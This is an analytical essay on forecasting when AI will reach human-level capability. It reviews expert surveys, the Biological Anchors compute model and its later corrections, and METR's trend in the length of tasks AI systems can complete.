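At the 25-year mark, the proliferation experts had given an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts' forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference on questions about borders, although both groups still beat the base rate.

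This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it comes from very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the scores count Pakistan and North Korea twice because both groups had assessed them. Tetlock and colleagues also chose variables that change slowly and have known causes. They acknowledge that critics could attribute the result to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

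Forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years, and thinks the risk stays constant, should give it a 67% chance within twenty-five (1 − 0.8⁵). Most people who gave at least 10% for the shorter period gave a lower probability for the longer one than this formula does.

In both domains and for every period, the average of enough forecasts was more accurate than both the typical individual and the base rate, and the benefit of averaging was largest at 25 years. Averaging cancels the random part of people's errors but not the errors that the whole group shares.

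### Ninety-five predictions of AI

Armstrong and Sotala, who were pessimistic about experts, examined 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Predictions fifty years apart were common. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 labelled as non-expert. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones.

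That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts at all. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the shares for four groups:

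| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Groups now seem to differ in when they expect AGI, though the data are sparse. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, possibly because they know more, but also because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes this kind of selection, together with the greater chance that an optimistic prediction gets published, as the only plausible large bias in collections of AI predictions.

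Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that the failed ones had put AI about as far in the future. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the failures had to be mostly short-range. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 42 years.

The wide spread of dates does not depend on the mislabelled column. If competent people give dates fifty years apart, most of them are wrong by decades, and a reader has no good way to tell which dates are better.

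### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey can reach researchers who are missing from collections like this one because they never chose to publish a predicted date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has run the largest series of expert surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that nearly all its questions repeated those of 2016 and 2022, which makes changes over time easier to interpret. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According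 to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to compile its invitation list.

AI Impacts asks about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is possible when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions assume that science continues without disruption, so a great war or a ban on research would not make the answers wrong. Both are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table shows the years by which the combined answers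 give each milestone a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do all the work of a surgeon or a bricklayer. Full automation of occupations should therefore be possible no later than automation of all tasks, but survey respondents put it decades later. In 2023, even the date for a 10% chance was ten years later for occupations (2037) than for tasks (2027).

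AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI, and most of the gap must come from the difference between the questions. Since no one answered both, the gap doesn't mean that any researcher contradicted themselves.

Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large but thinks the definitions and wording explain part of it. One likely cause is that "task" makes people picture something short with a clear result, such as translating a page, and AI has improved at many of these. "Occupation" makes them picture a person who deals with clients, notices when something has gone wrong and takes the blame. Respondents may also find it hard to ignore whether AI would be adopted when they imagine a hospital without surgeons.

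The order of the questions may matter too. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asks people about several particular ones and has them name one they expect to be among the last automated. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. People who answer about "every task" don't get this prompt, and may think of typical tasks instead of the hardest one.

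A smaller change of wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which the machines are 50% likely to exist, and others how likely the machines are to exist within a given number of years. People asked for probabilities tend to give answers that imply later dates. This could be because they raise their probabilities too little as the period grows longer, as Tetlock's forecasters did.

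If respondents had a settled view of when AI will reach this level, a new wording would move their answers by only a few years. A shift of 56 years suggests that many of them form a view when they read the question. Surveying more people would not close the gap, because averaging 1,580 answers already removes most of the random error. The survey also gives no basis for choosing between the averages for the two wordings.

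The median date for AI to do every task has also changed between surveys. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey and stayed almost the same until 2022, then fell by 13 years in little more than a year and by 5 more in the next survey. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to favor an earlier date should move the date now, so revisions should go in both directions about equally often. The large revision is understandable, because ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and surprised many people. But if one product can move the median by 13 years, people should have quoted the earlier median with much wider margins than they usually did.

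Several of the 2023 survey's shorter-term predictions can soon be checked. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. They made forecasts for dates between 2024 and 2100 and spent months trying, without success, to persuade each other. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

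Some of the nearer-term forecasts can now be checked, and on AI both groups underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The experts did better, having given the outcome almost four times the probability, but both groups had thought it very unlikely.

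The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same people. Sarma and colleagues report that the panel's median expert expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report, gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

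Those dates depend on a condition that is easy to lose in a headline. They apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel takes to have happened if most panellists agree that it has. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the date by which they would give it an even chance is later. (This is approximate, since it multiplies the medians of two questions.)

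The panel's answer is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, whose respondents saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, including physical ones, by 2042. The panel's experts answered more than a year later, after much further progress, yet gave a later date for a definition that excludes mainly physical jobs. The Cybernews poll differs even more from the panel, with 22% of researchers saying that AGI already exists and another 24% expecting it within two years. That poll defined AGI only as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Differences in who answered and what they took AGI to mean seem to matter more than developments in AI between the surveys.

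LEAP's short-range forecasts have repeated the tournament's pattern of underestimating AI progress. The panel forecast the time horizon of AI systems at the end of 2026, meaning the length of task they could complete with an 80% success rate, and systems had nearly reached the forecast by May. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent results on standard tests of AI systems suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

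### From one year to thirty

Tetlock and colleagues offer some support for giving extra weight to the views about 2050 of forecasters who did well on the panel's next-year questions. Proliferation experts were slightly more accurate than others at five years and were still more accurate at twenty-five. On borders, where experts had no advantage at five years, accuracy fell faster than on proliferation. However, this pattern covers only two topics, and the same forecasters give a reason for caution.

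In 1997 they had also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The proliferation experts gave it 5% within ten years and 11% within twenty-five, while the others gave it 13% and 18%. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave nearly the same estimates for fifty years (29% and 30%) and a hundred years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had scored better would barely have changed an estimate of the risk of war by 2097. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that a single nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73.

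The gap between the forecasts people have been tested on and long-range ones is even larger for superforecasters. Muehlhauser points out that most questions in the project that made Tetlock's superforecasters well known covered only the next one to six months. A person can do well on these by following the news closely and changing their estimates often, but that is of little use for forecasting a date in 2050. Small errors in growth rates also compound. A forecast of 8% annual growth when the true rate is 10% will be less than 2% too low after one year, but about 42% too low after thirty.

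*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about one tournament, concludes that the tournament's long-range answers read more like opinion polls than predictions. The same seems true of the AI surveys. They show that many informed people think machines may be able to do every task by the 2040s, which is reason enough for a government to include that possibility in its plans. But neither the respondents' record nor their agreement with one another supports treating the date as known. A government that adopts the 2040s as a working hypothesis should also look at what the same kind of researchers say about occupations before it settles on one figure.

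The panels expected benchmark progress too late, but this doesn't show that their dates for AGI or for social change are too late by a similar amount, or at all. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that someone can grade quickly, and developers work hard to improve on it. A hospital that wants AI to take over a job also needs machines that can handle unusual cases, rules about who is liable for mistakes, and patients who accept the result.

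Whether the misses should change a forecaster's mind depends on why she chose a late date. If she said 2050 because she expected AI systems to improve slowly, she was wrong about the pace and should choose an earlier date. But if she thinks high test scores will take decades to turn into competent professional work, benchmarks have not yet tested her reason. A median of 2050 combines both kinds of forecaster. To find out how many panellists should change their minds, the institute would have to ask each of them which test results they expect by the year they expect AGI.

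## The Biological Anchors model and its correction

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a developer would need to train transformative AI, and when somebody could afford that much. She based the first estimate on facts about brains, genes and evolution, which gave the model its name. Panellists can give a date for AGI without saying how they reached it, but Cotra published the steps behind her timeline, so readers could later find the one that went wrong.

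### How much computation it would take

Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra wanted the figure for a system that could make the economy grow ten times as fast, if developers had to build it with the methods of 2020. Her main estimate assumes a neural network and uses this formula:

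training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the network does for each second of experience. H is the *horizon length*, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether one version of the network does better than a slightly different one. K × P^α is the number of such trials, which rises with P, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network. She estimated from existing systems that α is about 0.8 and K is about 1,700.

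Suppose a developer wants a network that can master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra assumed a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹, and a horizon of one hour:

1. P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10⁷, and multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ trials.
2. Each trial takes 3,600 seconds × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
3. The whole training therefore takes about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost roughly $200 million in 2020.

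(Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of P, which would make the result 17 times as large, but the answer she gives matches 3 × 10⁹.)

For transformative AI, Cotra assumed a network that does about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the human brain. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, and the skills it learns may carry over to longer tasks. But a transformative system may have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected that ability over whole lifetimes, so training it might take trials that last months or years. She therefore used three versions of the neural network estimate, along with three other anchors, and gave each a weight:

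| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes in its first 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Trials of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Trials of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Trials of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
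| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor depends mostly on nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, at 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumed a population of 10²¹. Together they do 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution. In the 10% of cases where even this is too little, she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

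She also lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have built the system by now if so little were enough. The median of the combined distribution is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. At 2020 prices, that would have cost about 10¹⁸ dollars, or about ten thousand times the world's annual output.

### When supply meets need

Developers get closer to that amount when they spend more, chips get cheaper, or better algorithms reach the same result with less computation. *Effective compute* combines these factors by multiplying the computation used to train a model by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes it as A × C, where C is training computation and A is the algorithmic multiplier. If a developer doubles its training computation and its algorithms become three times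 as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold.

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait is

years = log(needed / available) / log(yearly growth)

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 review of the model, Scott Alexander reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while later measurements put the factor at about 10.7. Growing from the 10²³ FLOP of 2020 to 10³⁵ FLOP, an increase of 10¹² times, would take about 22 years at the first rate (12 / log₁₀ 3.6), until about 2042, and about 12 years at the second (12 / log₁₀ 10.7), until about 2032.

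Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she did not expect growth to stay constant. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, double about every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly as it approached 1% of a large country's output. Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra says her median had moved from roughly 2050 to about 2040.

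An error in the growth rate changes the forecast much more than an error in the starting point. If Cotra had been wrong by a factor of three about the computation available in 2020, the date would have moved by less than a year. Her growth rate was too low by a factor of three, and that error compounds every year, reaching a factor of nearly half a million after twelve years.

### The input with the least research behind it

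Alexander traces most of the error to algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, or a factor of 1.3. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, later estimated 200%, or a factor of 3.0. Cotra's figure of 3.6 for annual growth in effective compute implies that she expected physical compute to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year (3.6 divided by 1.3). Epoch's estimate for physical compute is 3.6, which matches her figure for effective compute only by coincidence. The table shows the effect of correcting either input or both, with growth rates held constant.

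| Correction | Physical computation | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Physical computation only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithms only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had warned that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which meant the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

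Halving every 16 months is a gain of about 68% a year, so Cotra's estimate was well below her own source's. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test with a clear score, but not at a transformative system, which does not exist yet. Her argument was reasonable, but it led her to adjust the estimate in the wrong direction. As Alexander explains, later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. About 30% of the error on algorithms came from Cotra's adjustment, and the rest came from the study itself. The study's figure did not hold up well even for image classifiers, for which Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of nine months in 2022.

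Epoch's factor of 3.0 is also an estimate, and Epoch acknowledges that it had few data points, combined different tests, and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Some critics think 3.0 is too high, and one cautious scenario from 2025 uses 1.5. If physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, that lower figure would make the wait about 16 years instead of 12. Another analysis suggested that developers catching up with an existing level of ability may improve their efficiency by a factor of as much as 60 a year, although a critic objected that most of this result came from a few unusually inefficient models.

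Cotra did much better on spending. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to forecast several inputs to her model. OpenAI exceeded their forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 as early as 2022, when it trained GPT-4 for an estimated $50 million. Although participants had two more years of data than Cotra, their inputs would have moved her median in the wrong direction, from about 2050 to about 2090.

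### Davidson's revision and the report card of 2025

Cotra assumed that people do research at a steady pace, although AI systems might do some of it. Tom Davidson added this feedback in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold each year, that would take about seven years. Davidson's median estimate was three years, because in his model AI speeds up research and investors respond by spending more.

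*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating the total computation needed. His revision moved the median from 2053 to 2043 and kept her low estimate of algorithmic progress.

In early 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch's figures. Alexander writes that the corrected model gives AGI in 2030, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. But Crox also changed the total requirement. He started from a version of the model that predicted full automation of the economy in 2040:

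| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is the average of three scenarios that Crox built from the two changes: a central one for 2027–2028, an aggressive one for 2026 and a conservative one for 2035.

Growth rates can be roughly measured, but the lower requirement depends on a guess. Crox estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that developers had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train them. He then applied Davidson's estimate of how much more compute it takes to get from a small share of tasks to all of them. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Crox said the 2.5% was hard to support with data and thought anything from 1% to 10% possible. Measured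 growth therefore accounts for only about five of the twelve years between 2040 and 2028, and the rest depends on the guess.

### What worms can tell us about AI

Other critics thought better inputs would not have fixed the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, responded to the model with a dialogue, which Alexander's 2022 post quotes. In it, a defender of the model says the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that two years before the end of the world there will be another biological estimate "showing that AGI is 30 years away".

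The defender's hindcast does show that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Extrapolations of population growth from Charlemagne's time and from Napoleon's would also have given roughly the same date for infinite population. Yudkowsky's reply is no easier to test, because it could be true of any forecast until AGI arrives. It also gives no reason to prefer an earlier date.

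One reply to Alexander's review argues that nobody has explained why the computation done by nematodes should tell us anything about how humans became intelligent, and that a method that produces and keeps an estimate based on it deserves suspicion. Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the model gives nearly the same date with only the most plausible anchor, a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days. (He puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but in Cotra's report it is 10⁴¹.) The critic compares this to an economist who expects 2.5% growth but also allows for the Second Coming and for generous aliens, and says a prime minister would not be reassured to hear that the last two cancel out.

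Alexander is right about the median, but the criticism still matters for the extremes. The evolution anchor and "none of these" together have 20% of the weight and produce much of the probability that transformative AI comes very late or not at all. Events since 2020 don't show whether that 20% was reasonable, because nobody has yet trained a transformative system.

Alexander also thinks METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since systems can now do much longer tasks. This confuses the length of task a system can complete with Cotra's horizon, which is the time it takes to get feedback in training. If a system trained mostly on quick feedback can do hours of work, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

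*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the report's estimates of required computation span more than 20 orders of magnitude, so it should hardly reduce anybody's uncertainty about the date. But growth in computation narrows the range of dates considerably. Crossing 20 orders of magnitude takes 36 years if computation grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, and 19 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7. That is still a wide range for planning, though much narrower than "some time or never".

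Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date of transformative AI. The later limit has held up well so far. Even the evolution anchor is only 18 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, a gap that constant growth at Cotra's rate would close in 32 years, so transformative AI this century does not depend on a favourable choice of anchor. The earlier limit has done worse. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving by the median date of many current forecasts, mostly because of a growth rate that turned out to be wrong.

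### A growth rate for future discoveries

Cotra's model assumes only that discoveries will keep making training cheaper at a steady rate. It does not predict any particular discovery, so Popper's argument that nobody can know tomorrow's results today does not apply to it directly. Yudkowsky doubted the assumption of a steady rate. According to Alexander, he expected a change of paradigm that no such rate could capture, as when people who could not build an aeroplane in 1900 could build one in 1920. He also thought AI would come before the 2050s, because current methods would succeed sooner if they were good enough, and if they were not, researchers would find better ones in the meantime.

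This argument leaves out the possibility that current methods fail and nobody finds a replacement for decades. It also gives no date. But opinion has moved in the direction Yudkowsky expected, and so has Cotra's median.

It is less clear whether the paradigm has changed. In 2024 developers began to get much better results by letting models compute for longer before answering, which researchers call *test-time compute*. Alexander thinks this was too small a change to count, and says that scaling has mostly worked as Cotra expected. The critic who objected to the nematodes disagrees. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. If so, much of the recent progress came from something Cotra was not measuring. Another reader replied that test-time compute gave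 developers about two years of progress almost free, but that they cannot keep this up for long because it soon costs more than hiring people.

Yudkowsky was therefore partly right about how progress would happen. Developers found an important source of improvement outside training, but they applied it to the kind of model Cotra had in mind, and they still build much larger data centres every few years.

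Two critics looked at the inputs instead. The blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thought this missed the point, because a model can still calculate something useful from an assumption. Chips have also kept improving, so events have not supported that criticism. But Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms came from one paper about image classifiers, and that readers should trust the results less for that reason. He found the weakest input years before better data came out, just by reading how Cotra had estimated it, though he did not say whether algorithms would improve faster or slower than she assumed.

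Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. To see how much a range could matter, suppose a forecaster in 2020 had given equal chances to yearly factors of 1.3, 1.7 and 3.0 for algorithms, and kept Cotra's other estimates. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude would then have taken about 22, 18 or 13 years, so even with a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP there would have been a one-in-three chance of meeting it by 2033. Hobbhahn's criticism has held up best, because he identified both the error and its direction.

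### When a forecast misses, which part is to blame?

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that experiments never test a hypothesis in isolation. Physicists derive a prediction from a theory together with assumptions about their instruments and the conditions of the experiment. If the prediction fails, they know that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but they cannot deduce which.

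Forecasters face the same problem with the formula for the waiting time, because they cannot tell from a better date alone which input to correct. Suppose everyone agrees that 2032 is a better forecast than Cotra's later date. We can keep her requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP and raise growth from 3.6 to 10.7 times a year, which gives a wait of 11.7 years. Or we can keep her growth rate and lower the requirement to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a figure that at least one forecaster who used her framework had preferred, which gives a wait of 11.6 years.

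Growth can be measured before AGI arrives, and the measurements show that Cotra's rate was too low for 2020–2025. They do not show that her estimate of the compute AGI requires was right, and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction. Her predicted date has not yet been proven wrong, because AGI has not arrived. Alexander says that the corrected model "matches the current vibes", which compares it with what forecasters now believe. Many of them have seen the same growth data, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rest of the model is correct.

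The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such repairs. A good repair predicts something new that turns out to be true, while a bad one only removes the conflict with the evidence. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and assumed an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and others found Neptune close to that place in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet they called Vulcan, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravity.

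Epoch measured the new growth rate separately, which makes it a better correction than one invented to keep the original date. But on its own it only replaces one date with another. Crox's version also predicts intermediate steps. In his central scenario, AI can do at least 10% of the work in AI research by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028. People can check each figure separately, long before they have to argue about AGI. The results depend on how they measure a share of research, so a fair test needs a definition chosen in advance.

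Crox expected the data centres used to train the leading systems of 2027 to cost about $10 billion. When a reader asked whether this was too low, he agreed that they would very likely cost more. He added that companies seem to use only about 5% of their computing budget for a single training run, instead of something like half, and that this partly saves the model's predictions. That may be true, but he changed this second assumption after the cost prediction already looked too low, and he made no new prediction from the change.

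Algorithmic progress is even easier to reinterpret in the model's defense. Researchers can define it narrowly, as the fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed score. But they could also count test-time compute and any other unexpected source of improvement as better algorithms. The multiplier would then fit any history, because it would include all improvement that growth in training computation doesn't explain. To keep the model testable, a forecaster has to choose the definition before new results come in.

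The length of the current boom is another uncertain input. Crox thought that physical computation could keep growing at its recent rate only until about 2030, after which a single company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for its next data centre. Algorithms would probably slow down as well. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, their progress depends partly on the computation available for experiments:

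dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the computation spent on experiments, λ is how strongly progress depends on it, and a β above zero represents ideas becoming harder to find. If effective compute grew 10.7 times a year until 2030 and 3.6 times a year after that, developers would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in about 2033, a year later than without a slowdown. They would reach the long-horizon anchor of 10³⁸ in about 2038 instead of 2035.

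The number of anchors also limits how often a defender of the model can postpone its date. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor in 2025, but transformative AI did not arrive. It will pass the short-horizon anchor in about 2028 and 10³⁵ in about 2032. If transformative AI has still not arrived, a defender can claim that the long-horizon anchor was the right one, which postpones the date by three years at the same growth rate, and then the evolution anchor, the last in the model, which postpones it by three more. If growth slows to 3.6 times a year, each of these changes postpones the date by more than five years.

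## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do

METR's time horizons describe what AI systems can already do, whereas nobody can check Cotra's compute requirement until a transformative system exists. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses these horizons to compare systems as different as GPT-2 (2019) and o3 (2025). The horizon grew so regularly that many forecasters, including the team behind the scenario AI 2027, began to extrapolate the trend.

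### From timed professionals to a trend line

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest takes a person three seconds: pick the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The researchers then took four steps:

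1. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated the length.
2. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts.
3. For each system, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task.
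4. They plotted the systems' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and drew a straight line through them.

The curve in the third step is logistic:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Such a system would complete about 88% of six-minute tasks and 12% of ten-hour ones.

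A time horizon is an average over tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original task suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works, which is usually much less.

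GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubles every 207 days on the trend fitted to all the systems, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon of any single system is much less certain. The researchers trust the growth rate more because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every system's measured horizon, which would affect the rate less.

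The growth rate matters more for the forecast than the starting point, as in Cotra's model. Kwa and colleagues started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, about eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). AI would reach a one-month horizon 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

### Which years to extend

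In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, measured 14 models on it, and published doubling times for several periods. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on this suite, 3.8 doublings short of a working month. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, 7.2 doublings short. The table extends both horizons from February 2026.

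| Models released since | Doubling time | Wait at 50% | A working month at 50% | A working month at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 340 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 500 days | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 2019 | 207 days | 790 days | April 2028 | February 2030 |

(The last doubling time is from the 2025 paper. METR's January figure for the whole period is 196 days. The last column assumes that both horizons double at the same rate, as they roughly did in the 2025 paper.)

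The dates span three years, although they all start from one model's results. Changing the success rate moves them about as much as changing the window.

A trend measured over a longer period depends less on how any one model happens to score. Kwa and colleagues first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, and found a doubling time of about six months across both years but about three months for 2024 alone. They thought an extrapolation from so little data would not be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well.

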